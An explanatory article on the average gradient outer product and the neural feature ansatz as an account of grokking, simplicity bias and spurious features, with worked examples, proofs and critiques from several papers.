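# Average gradients as an explanation of grokking, simplicity bias and spurious features in neural networks

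## Grokking, simple features and the matrices that describe them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. A computer measures the network's error on a collection of labelled examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The goal is high accuracy on examples held back from training, called test accuracy (or validation accuracy in some papers).

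In this literature, a feature is a pattern in the input that the network's output depends on, such as a patch of pixels or a weighted sum of several measurements. Networks learn their features during training, and researchers disagree about why they learn the ones they do. Since 2022, a group around Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Neil Mallinar and Mikhail Belkin has argued that a single matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP), explains much of this. They propose that a network learns to amplify the inputs that most influence its output. They have used this idea to explain three behaviours that had puzzled people who train networks: grokking, simplicity bias and reliance on spurious features.

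### Three puzzles

The oddest is grokking, a sharp rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached 100%. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96, and results wrap around like hours on a clock, so every possible question fits in a finite table. The network was trained on half the table, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the rest. It memorised its half almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but made very little progress on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get it right. Its error on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again, so stopping training when that error started to rise,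 as is usually advised, would have missed the improvement.

Power and colleagues found that with more training data, the delay between the two accuracy curves mostly disappears. On a related task, weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. The division run, however, used no weight decay.

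Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label even when others predict it equally well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images in two halves, a handwritten digit and a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half gave the answer away. They trained four standard image networks, and all four reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Swapping the photographs around between test images left the outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits scrambled them. The photographs were not too hard to learn: a network that had only those to go on got 95.4% right. The bias can also cost accuracy. In an artificial dataset where the simplest feature was right 95% of the time and all the others were always right, networks still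 relied on the simplest one and stopped at about 95%. (What "simple" ought to mean is a matter of dispute; Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs.)

A spurious feature is a pattern correlated with the label in the training data but not causally related to it. *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) mentions plates that appear with food and fingers that appear with sticking plasters. The paper also reports a new example, in which a kernel-based model, not a neural network, was trained to judge from a photograph whether a person was wearing lipstick. The model depended heavily on the eyes, presumably because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. Giving every test face the same pair of eyes sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while giving every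 face the same lips reduced it much less.

Training accuracy does not distinguish the models in any of these cases. It was almost perfect both when the transformer had memorised half a table and after it had learned to divide, and it would be just as high for a network that recognised trucks as for one that recognised the digit 1. We therefore want to measure which parts of the input a model relies on.

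### Two matrices

Suppose a function $f$ turns $d$ input numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one output. Its gradient at $x$, written $\nabla f(x)$, lists how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. Gradient descent uses gradients with respect to the weights, but this section concerns gradients with respect to the inputs, with the weights held fixed. A classifier with $c$ classes has $c$ outputs and so $c$ gradients. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) set these side by side as the columns of a $d \times c$ table, the Jacobian.

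To form an outer product, multiply the gradient, written as a column, by the same gradient written as a row. The result is a $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $u$ and column $v$ is the derivative for input $u$ times the derivative for input $v$. The AGOP is the average of these matrices over the $n$ training points:

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

With several outputs the Jacobian takes the place of the gradient, which amounts to adding up the matrices for the separate outputs.

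Consider $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient is $(3, 1)$ everywhere, so every training point contributes the same matrix and the average is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the squared sensitivities, 9 for the first input and 1 for the second. The off-diagonal 3 is positive because raising either input pushes the output the same way. The eigenvectors of the matrix are the directions that it scales without turning. The top one points along $(3, 1)$, the direction in which the output increases fastest, and has eigenvalue 10. The other points along $(1, -3)$ and has eigenvalue 0, because moving in that direction doesn't change the output ($3 \times 1 - 3 = 0$).

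Now take $f = x_1 x_2$, with gradient $(x_2, x_1)$, and average over just two points, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. At $(1,0)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$; at $(0,1)$ it is $(1, 0)$. So

$$G = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

half the identity matrix. Both inputs matter equally and no direction stands out. The off-diagonal entries are zero even though this function consists of nothing but an interaction between its two inputs, so a zero there does not mean that the inputs act separately. It means that the two derivatives, multiplied together and averaged over these particular points, come to nothing. Add the point $(1, 1)$ to the data and the off-diagonal entries become positive. The matrix also cannot identify the function: $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ gives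 exactly the same half identity on the same two points.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes a diagonal entry of the AGOP as the average squared gradient for one input, and an off-diagonal entry as the average similarity between the gradients for two inputs. Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in slides for a conference talk, call the AGOP "supervised PCA". Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, while the top eigenvectors of the AGOP are the directions in which the output varies most. However, PCA normally subtracts the mean first, whereas *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) describes the AGOP as an uncentred covariance matrix of the gradients. Subtracting the mean would make the matrix for $3x_1 + x_2$ zero, because that function's gradient never varies. Radhakrishnan and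 colleagues do subtract the mean in their experiments on photographs of house numbers, so the definition leaves the user some choice.

For an image, the full matrix is too large to read, but its diagonal has one entry per pixel value and can be displayed as a picture that is bright where small changes affect the output. The top eigenvector can also be displayed as a picture. In a model that detects glasses, one would expect the upper part of the face to be bright. UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* uses this example to explain the work to the public.

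The neural feature matrix (NFM) is computed from the weights instead. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which has one row for each unit in the layer, and the NFM is $W^\top W$. If the input changes by a small vector $v$, the layer's output changes by $Wv$, whose squared length is $v^\top W^\top W v$. The NFM therefore shows which input directions the layer amplifies and which it damps. Computing it requires neither data nor knowledge of the later layers.

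The NFM and the AGOP don't have to agree. Suppose a network computes $3x_1 + x_2$ with a single hidden unit that has weights $(3, 1)$ and outputs its value unchanged. Its NFM equals its AGOP. A second network could copy the two inputs into two hidden units and multiply them by 3 and 1 only at the output. It computes the same function, so it has the same AGOP, but its NFM is the identity. If the two matrices agree in real networks, training must have caused it.

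### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz (NFA) is the conjecture that training does bring it about. An ansatz is a form that one posits first and checks afterwards. In words: in a trained network, each layer amplifies its inputs in proportion to their influence on the final output. In symbols, writing $h_\ell$ for the input to layer $\ell$ and $W_\ell$ for its weights,

$$W_\ell^\top W_\ell \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{h_\ell} f(x_i)\, \nabla_{h_\ell} f(x_i)^\top\right)^{s}, \qquad s > 0 .$$

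Raising a symmetric matrix like this one to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. With $s = 1/2$, two eigenvalues in a ratio of 100 to 1 in the AGOP would be in a ratio of 10 to 1 in the NFM. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), which offers a rival formula for $W^\top W$, states the ansatz with an unspecified positive power. According to *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the value $1/2$ and proved that the ansatz holds with it for two-layer linear networks under idealised training.

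Papers state the ansatz in different ways. The first version of the preprint by Radhakrishnan and colleagues said the two matrices "capture similar sets of features". Mallinar and colleagues write that they are highly correlated, and the formula above makes them proportional. A correlation of 0.9 would support the claim of high correlation but rule out proportionality. The usual measure, defined by Beaglehole and colleagues, unrolls each matrix into a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when the matrices are proportional. For matrices of this type the cosine is never negative, and in small examples it can be high even when the matrices are quite different. The network above whose NFM is the identity still scores 0.71 against $\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. With 10,000 inputs instead of two, the same comparison between an identity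 matrix and a single direction gives 0.01, so a high score on images is much stronger evidence of similarity. The measured scores vary by layer and dataset, and some networks do not follow the ansatz.

### Kernel regression and the recursive feature machine

A network learns its features and its predictions in the same process, so it is hard to tell what the features contribute. To study the two separately, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a much older kind of model.

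A kernel machine predicts by comparison. It stores the training examples and rates a new input by its similarity to each, using a similarity function (the kernel) fixed in advance. One common choice is the Laplace kernel, $K(x, z) = \exp(-\lVert x - z\rVert / L)$, which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and sinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the constant $L$ sets. The prediction is a weighted sum,

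$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

and the weights $\alpha_i$ follow from the demand that $f$ give the right label at every training point. That makes $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, which a computer can solve outright.

For instance, suppose two training examples have labels 1 and 0 and a similarity of 0.5. The equations are $\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_2 = 1$ and $0.5\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0$, so $\alpha_1 = 4/3$ and $\alpha_2 = -2/3$. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.4 to the second gets the prediction $0.8 \times 4/3 - 0.4 \times 2/3 = 0.8$. The only other part of the method is an optional term, ridge regularisation, which makes the fit smoother but less exact.

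An ordinary kernel machine cannot learn features. The Laplace kernel compares inputs by plain distance, which gives every coordinate equal weight. If the label depends on a dozen pixels out of ten thousand, the other pixels dominate the distance. Very wide networks with suitably scaled starting weights share this limitation, because they behave like kernel machines with a fixed kernel. Researchers call such training lazy because the network's internal features barely change, and call training rich when they change substantially.

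The recursive feature machine (RFM) adds feature learning to a kernel machine by way of the AGOP. It replaces plain distance with a weighted one, $\lVert x - z\rVert_M^2 = (x - z)^\top M (x - z)$, where $M$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, and then works in rounds:

1. Start with $M$ equal to the identity, which gives plain distance.
2. Fit the kernel machine to the training data, using the current $M$.
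3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function at the training points.
4. Replace $M$ by the AGOP, or by a power of it, and go back to step 2.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the AGOP itself, while Mallinar and colleagues use its square root in all their experiments. The experiments run for few rounds, with one for the face photographs, five for the house numbers and thirty for modular arithmetic. Some update only the diagonal of $M$, which re-weights individual inputs but cannot pick out combinations of them.

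In the linear example, if the fitted function is close to $3x_1 + x_2$, then $M$ becomes roughly $\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the squared distance between two points becomes the squared difference between their values of $3x_1 + x_2$. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ are about 3.2 apart in Euclidean distance, but their distance under this matrix is zero because $3x_1 + x_2$ equals 3 at both. The next fit can therefore apply what is learned at one point to the other.

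This feedback loop can only build on the first fit, so if that fit is sensitive mainly to noise, the loop will amplify noise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare the loop to boosting, a family of methods that improve a weak predictor by applying it repeatedly, and note that the loop works as long as the AGOP estimate rises above the noise level.

The RFM uses gradients but not gradient descent. Without ridge regularisation, every round fits the training data exactly, so the training error is zero throughout and cannot explain any change between rounds. Only $M$ passes from one round to the next, so if test accuracy jumps in round ten, $M$ is the cause. Nobody can run such a clean test on an ordinary network because, as Mallinar and colleagues point out, gradient descent stops changing the weights once the training error reaches zero.

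Recursive feature machines (RFMs) are kernel machines with no layers and no gradual optimisation. They can still grok, which shows that re-weighting by the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is enough to produce grokking in such a model. Whether transformers grok the same way remains open. An RFM also learns a matrix only for the raw input, the counterpart of a network's first layer, and has no equivalent of the deeper layers.

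### Where the idea came from

Statisticians used the average outer product of gradients long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues trace it to work by Härdle and Stoker in 1989. The statisticians were studying multi-index functions, which depend on their input only through a few directions and can be written as $f(x) = g(Ax)$, where $A$ has few rows. The gradient of such a function lies in the space that the rows of $A$ span, so the matrix has zero eigenvalues in every irrelevant direction, and its other eigenvectors give the relevant ones. In parallel work, researchers studying dynamical systems call these relevant directions active subspaces.

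The expected gradient outer product (EGOP), as defined in the glossary of *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), uses the true function behind the data and averages over the whole input distribution, whereas the AGOP uses a fitted model and averages over a sample. Because the true function is unknown, the EGOP has to be estimated from a fitted model. *Nonparametric Online Regression while Learning the Metric* (2017) describes a method that fits a kernel regression, estimates its gradients by finite differences, and averages their outer products. Under suitable assumptions, this estimate converges to the EGOP. *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations* (2018), a dissertation, used the estimated matrix to measure distances between data points, which gave better predictions than plain distance on several real datasets. The dissertation and *The Expected Jacobian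 Outerproduct* (2020) extended the method to problems with many classes.

Even the loop had a precedent, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. In 2001, Hristache and co-authors alternated between estimating a function and estimating its gradient to find the relevant directions. So most parts of the RFM existed before 2022. The December 2022 preprint added the claim that neural networks do something equivalent on their own. Its first version made that claim only for the first layer, and a revision extended it to every layer. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues published the work in *Science* in March 2024 as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. Belkin's description of the paper was more guarded than its title. He told UC San Diego that it explained "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively.

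### Describes, drives, explains

The word "mechanism" in that title can cover three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the AGOP describes what a trained network uses. One can check this by comparing the AGOP with the weights, and by altering the inputs it highlights to see whether the output changes. The claim is not quite true by definition, because the AGOP records only sensitivity to small changes at the training points. Suppose $f = \tanh(100x_1) + 0.1x_2$, with training points at $x_1 = \pm 1$. The first term is almost a step from $-1$ to $+1$, and it determines nearly all of the output. But its gradient is practically zero at every training point, so the AGOP highlights $x_2$ instead. A confident classifier could behave much like this function.

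A stronger claim is that the AGOP causes the network's weights to take the form they do. Even close agreement at the end of training can't establish this. The gradient with respect to the input passes through the first-layer weights, so the weights shape the AGOP at least as directly as the AGOP could shape them, and a third factor might shape both. Supporting the claim requires changing the AGOP and checking whether learning changes too. The RFM does this, but in a kernel machine rather than a neural network.

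The most ambitious claim is that the matrix explains grokking, simplicity bias and spurious features. Showing that a network's weights are large on the digit, or on the eyes, once it depends on them is not enough to establish this. The loop amplifies whatever already has the most influence, so explaining these phenomena also requires showing why the digit gains influence before the truck does, and why the useful directions in modular division take hundreds of thousands of steps to dominate.

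## How closely trained weights match average gradients

The first evidence for the neural feature ansatz was a set of correlations. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained networks on 127 classification tasks and compared each layer's NFM with the AGOP taken at that layer's input. Of these tasks, 121 used tabular data, with about 29 columns on average, and the other six used photographs of faces or house numbers.

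The networks trained on tabular data had five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, consistently higher than the correlation between the NFM before and after training. First-layer correlations were higher still on four tasks with celebrity faces: 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. A first-layer matrix for these images has 27,648 rows and columns, one for each colour value in a 96-by-96 photograph, which is large enough for a high correlation to be informative. Deeper layers matched less well. In one rosy-cheeks network, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer, but the paper reports only that it exceeded 0.78 in the later layers.

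These are Pearson correlations, which subtract the average entry from each matrix before comparing them. This usually makes the comparison stricter than a plain cosine. The identity matrix and $\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, whose cosine was 0.71, have a Pearson correlation of only 0.33. However, adding the same constant to every entry of a matrix leaves its Pearson correlations unchanged, so two matrices can be perfectly correlated without being proportional.

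Two choices in the set-up improve the match. The first layer's starting weights were much closer to zero than usual, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 for the tables and 0.000001 for the images. For the tables, the NFM was also computed from the change in each layer's weights during training instead of from the final weights. Otherwise the NFM would include a contribution from the starting weights, which is close to a multiple of the identity and has nothing to do with the task. Removing it is reasonable for studying what training did, but the ansatz is about a network's actual weights, and the results for the tables compare the change in the weights with an AGOP that comes from the whole network.

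The match depends on the scale of the starting weights. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with five widths and five ways of setting the starting weights, the NFM and AGOP matched better in narrower networks and in networks that started near zero. *Feature learning as alignment* reports that with a large starting scale and ordinary training, the first layer's NFM still resembles the identity at the end, the AGOP picks out the relevant inputs only slightly, and the match never develops. Defenders of the ansatz can fairly reply that such a network, trained in the lazy regime, has learned no features for a formula to describe.

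One comparison in the preprint does not rely on the network's own AGOP, which its weights help to determine. For each of 12 face tasks, it compares the top eigenvector of the trained network's first-layer NFM with the top eigenvector of the matrix that an RFM learned from the same photographs. These two patterns of pixels had a correlation above 0.99 on every task, although the RFM is a very different learner and had no access to the network. The result covers only one direction per task, though, and the similarity may be due as much to the photographs as to either learner.

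### What the early proofs assume

The preprint contains five proofs that the two matrices match, each under restrictive assumptions:

| Network | Layers that training changes | First layer at the start | Training steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | First only | Zero | Any number | One |
| Any | First only | Zero | One | Any number |
| Two-layer linear, very wide | First only; random output weights | Zero | Any number | Any number |
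| Two-layer linear, very wide | Both | Zero | Two | Any number |
| ReLU, any depth, very wide | First only; random later layers | Anything | Any number | Average over Gaussian inputs |

The one-example case takes a few lines. Write the network as $f(x) = g(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first layer and $g$ is everything after it. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to $B$ is $\nabla g(Bx)\,x^\top$, a column times the row $x^\top$. Each step of gradient descent on the single example $(x, y)$ therefore adds some column times $x^\top$. Since $B$ starts at zero, after any number of steps it has the form $B = \alpha x^\top$ for some column $\alpha$, and so

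$$B^\top B = (\alpha^\top\alpha)\, x x^\top .$$

The gradient with respect to the input at any point $z$ is $\nabla f(z) = B^\top \nabla g(Bz) = x\,\big(\alpha^\top \nabla g(Bz)\big)$. This is a multiple of $x$, so its outer product with itself is a multiple of $xx^\top$. The NFM and the AGOP are proportional because both are multiples of $xx^\top$.

The last two steps do not depend on having one example. They require only that $B$ be a single column times a single row, which is true in all four proofs that start from zero. After one step on many examples, the row is $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels. In the linear networks, every update is the column of random output weights times some row. So in all four cases the network responds to only one direction in the input, and the matrices cannot disagree. The proofs do not cover networks that use two or more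 directions, which could violate the ansatz.

The remaining proof allows many directions. It covers ReLU networks of any depth whose later layers are random and infinitely wide. It also makes the common simplifying assumption that the weights in the gradient are fresh random copies, independent of the weights used to compute the output. On average, random later layers give every hidden unit the same influence on the output, independently of the other units, so the AGOP equals the NFM up to scale. But the theorem holds for any first layer, trained or not, so it cannot explain how training shapes the weights.

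### Why gradient descent aligns the matrices

Daniel Beaglehole, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Atish Agarwala looked for the missing cause in *Feature learning as alignment*. Their starting point is that the gradient with respect to a layer's input equals $W^\top$ times the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The AGOP therefore always has the form

$$W^\top K W ,$$

where $K$ is the same kind of matrix taken one step later, at the layer's output. $K$ shows which hidden units, and which combinations of them, influence the final answer. Take $K$ away and the NFM is left.

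If $K$ were the identity, the NFM and the AGOP would match automatically. To test whether this explains the match, the three researchers trained a network on the function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1$, with further inputs that had no effect on the label. $K$ was far from the identity, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their average, but the cosine between the NFM and the AGOP was still 0.93. When the researchers kept the eigenvalues of $K$ but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, the cosine fell to 0.53. The shared $W$ alone therefore produces a cosine of 0.53 on this task, and the rest requires $K$ and $W$ to be aligned. The researchers saw the same effect on the face photographs.

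Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment. Each update to a layer adds one term per training example, which is the gradient at the hidden units times the input, scaled by the error. $K$ is an average over the same hidden gradients. Training therefore changes the weights most in the hidden directions that already influence the output.

The authors make this precise for the first moments of training. Let $\bar W$ be the change in the weights since the start. Both $\bar W^\top \bar W$ and $\bar W^\top K \bar W$ begin at zero, and so do their rates of change. Their second derivatives are

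$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,\bar W^\top \bar W = 2\,X^\top D P D X, \qquad \frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,\bar W^\top K \bar W = 2\,X^\top D P^2 D X .$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, one per row, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the derivative of the loss at each example. Entry $(i, j)$ of $P$ is the dot product of the hidden gradients of examples $i$ and $j$. The expressions differ only in the power of $P$. Since $P$ and $P^2$ have the same eigenvectors, they are often similar. For example, if $P$ is a $2 \times 2$ matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the cosine between $P$ and $P^2$ is 0.98.

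The second derivatives become exactly proportional in the limit when the inputs are uniformly distributed on a high-dimensional sphere, the network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and initially outputs zero, and the number of examples grows faster than the input dimension but slower than its square. Nearly every pair of examples then has a similar dot product, so $P$ is close to a constant times a matrix of ones. Substituting this rank-one matrix into the formulas gives $X^\top y y^\top X$, whose only direction is $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the label-weighted sum from the one-step proof. The match is again perfect because a single direction dominates. The theorem also requires the target to have a linear part, which rules out functions such as $x_1 x_2$ on symmetric inputs.

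Real networks fit the account reasonably well. In fully connected networks, the image network VGG-11 and a small GPT-style language model, the matrices built from $\bar W$ matched better than the full matrices throughout training, especially early on and in deeper layers. In most experiments the full matrices caught up later, as the change in the weights outgrew the starting weights. The match failed on datasets of 1,024 examples with 1,024 inputs, designed so that the extra factor of $P$ would disrupt it. The correlation of the second derivatives dropped about as far as random matrix theory predicted.

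They also intervened in training with Speed Limited Optimization, a method that fixes the size of each layer's update regardless of the size of its gradient. Setting a high speed in the first layer and very low speeds elsewhere brought the correlation close to 1 whatever the starting scale, and made both matrices more similar to the true gradient matrix of the target. Making the first layer move further therefore improves both the match and the features. However, the intervention changes the AGOP only indirectly, through the speed of learning, so it does not test whether the AGOP drives the weights. The mathematical analysis applies to the start of training, and extending it would require tracking how $K$ changes.

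### An exponent that depends on depth

The preprint states the ansatz with the AGOP to the power 1, while later papers mostly use its square root. Edward Tansley, Estelle Massart and Coralia Cartis proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that in one family of networks the right power depends on the number of layers.

The family is deep linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ weight matrices in turn and have no ReLUs or other nonlinearities. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its layers still interact during training. The authors assume that adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that

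$$W_\ell W_\ell^\top = W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} .$$

Roughly speaking, each layer amplifies most what the previous layer passes on most strongly. Under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, layers that start balanced stay balanced. For two layers the network computes $W_2W_1x$, and its AGOP is

$$W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1 W_1^\top) W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2 .$$

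The NFM is therefore the square root of the AGOP. Each additional layer contributes another factor of $W_1^\top W_1$ by the same substitution, so with $L$ layers

$$W_1^\top W_1 = (\text{AGOP})^{1/L} .$$

The equality holds exactly throughout training. The power comes from the number of layers. If each of five layers doubles the signal in some direction, the output changes 32 times as fast as the input in that direction, so the AGOP has an eigenvalue of $32^2 = 1024$. The first layer doubles the signal only once, so its NFM has an eigenvalue of $2^2 = 4$, which is the fifth root of 1024.

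Ordinary networks do not start balanced, but weight decay gradually balances them. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the imbalance between adjacent layers shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and the match becomes exact in the long run. Experiments tested this on stacks of linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer, using the AGOP of the linear part. The cosine was highest at power $1/L$ from a balanced start, with or without much weight decay, and from a standard start once the weight decay was large enough. Deeper networks took longer to align, and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, sped up alignment.

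This supports the conjecture much better than the earlier proofs do, because it covers training of all layers with many examples and many directions. With a single output, however, balance forces every layer to have only one direction, and any power fits again. The result also weakens the conjecture. If the power is fixed in advance, the AGOP determines the NFM up to scale, but if the power is free, it determines only the NFM's eigenvectors and the order of its eigenvalues, and a researcher fits the rest.

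The exponent also has to differ between layers. Applying the substitution from layer $\ell$ onwards gives that layer an exponent of $1/(L - \ell + 1)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In a five-layer linear network, the first layer needs $1/5$, the fourth needs $1/2$ and the last needs 1. These values follow from theory for linear networks, so they don't need tuning. No comparable formula exists for networks with ReLUs, so researchers use $1/2$ by custom or try several values.

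Small powers also make high scores easier to get, because they pull the eigenvalues of a matrix closer together and so bring it nearer to the identity. In one of the five-layer experiments, the cosine between the NFM and the fifth root of the AGOP was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterward.

### A function that no power fits

For networks with ReLUs, the same paper gives a small counterexample. Take the function

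$$f(x) = [x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+ ,$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units compute it perfectly, one for each input. The first-layer weights are the identity matrix, and so is the NFM.

The AGOP depends on where the data lie. Suppose the four combinations of signs are equally common. When both inputs are positive the gradient is $(1, 1)$, when only one is positive it is $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and when neither is positive it is zero. (The paper prints the condition as $x > 1$, which should read $x > 0$.) Averaging the outer products gives

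$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac14\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The AGOP's eigenvalues are $3/4$ and $1/4$. Raising it to the power $\alpha$ makes their ratio $3^\alpha$, but the identity's eigenvalues are equal, so the two matrices can match only if $\alpha = 0$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, but this does not produce a match either, because the NFM stays diagonal while every positive power of the AGOP has off-diagonal entries.

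The cosine similarity between the matrices is 0.89, or 0.97 with the square root of the AGOP. Their Pearson correlation is exactly 1, because this AGOP is a quarter of the identity plus a constant in every entry. The measure in the 2022 preprint would therefore give a perfect score to a network that provably violates the ansatz. This is an extreme case because the network has only two inputs.

Tansley and his co-authors then repair the match in a way that should worry supporters of the ansatz. Add a third unit with incoming weights $(1, 1)$ and an outgoing weight of zero. The NFM becomes

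$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is proportional to the AGOP with power 1. The new unit has no effect on the output, so the network computes the same function as before and has the same AGOP. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on a unit that does nothing. A network that has come to rest under weight decay could not contain this unit, because nothing would counteract the decay of its incoming weights. The example concerns the weights a network could have, and the paper does not claim that training finds either version.

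### Gradients of the loss

Another objection is that, in networks with several outputs, rescaling one output can change the AGOP without changing the first-layer weights. Suppose a network outputs its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, unchanged, so that its NFM and AGOP are both the identity. If we multiply the second output by 10 and change the loss function to divide that output by 10 before comparing it with the label, training proceeds exactly as before and gives the same first-layer weights. But the AGOP is now $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}$, so the ansatz cannot hold for both versions of the network. This problem doesn't arise with a single output, because rescaling it multiplies the whole AGOP by a constant.

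Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, raise this objection and propose replacing the gradient of the output with the gradient of the loss:

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_h \ell_i\, \nabla_h \ell_i^\top ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $h$ is the input to the layer. The loss is the same number however one scales the outputs, so this version survives the change of description. They call it the equivariant NFA.

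Their derivation assumes a balance between noise and weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a few random examples, so the weights keep fluctuating even late in training. On average, this noise makes a layer's weights and activations larger, while weight decay makes them smaller. If these effects cancel, the network is at a local minimum, and the lengths of the activations and gradients vary little between examples, then the NFM, the matrix of loss gradients and the corresponding matrix of activations are all proportional to one another.

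The paper acknowledges that the conditions conflict. Together they would require the jitter to vanish, which it generally does not do with small batches. The paper expects this problem to be worst in early layers, and later layers did align better in its measurements. The rosy-cheeks network showed the reverse pattern, with the best match in the first layer. Poorer alignment in early layers is a problem for using the equivariant version to explain which pixels a network relies on. In the paper's fully connected networks, more weight decay always improved the alignment. This paper also made choices that help alignment, scaling every gradient and activation to the same length and subtracting the mean, because pilot experiments had shown the strongest effects that way.

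### An exact formula at the end of training

Both versions of the ansatz are approximate. *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, by Enric Boix-Adsera, Neil Mallinar, James Simon and Mikhail Belkin, gives an exact formula for the NFM. Mallinar and Belkin had earlier worked on recursive feature machines, so the alternative comes partly from the group that promoted the ansatz.

The formula, FACT for short, follows from the definition of a stationary point, where the gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights is zero. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the objective is the average loss plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. For a layer that multiplies its input $h_i$ by $W$, the condition is

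$$\lambda W + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial (Wh_i)}\, h_i^\top = 0 .$$

Multiply from the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top$ times the gradient at the layer's output is the gradient at its input, $\nabla_h\ell_i$. Rearranging gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top .$$

The formula has no unspecified constant of proportionality and no exponent to choose. It applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, whatever the rest of the network does.

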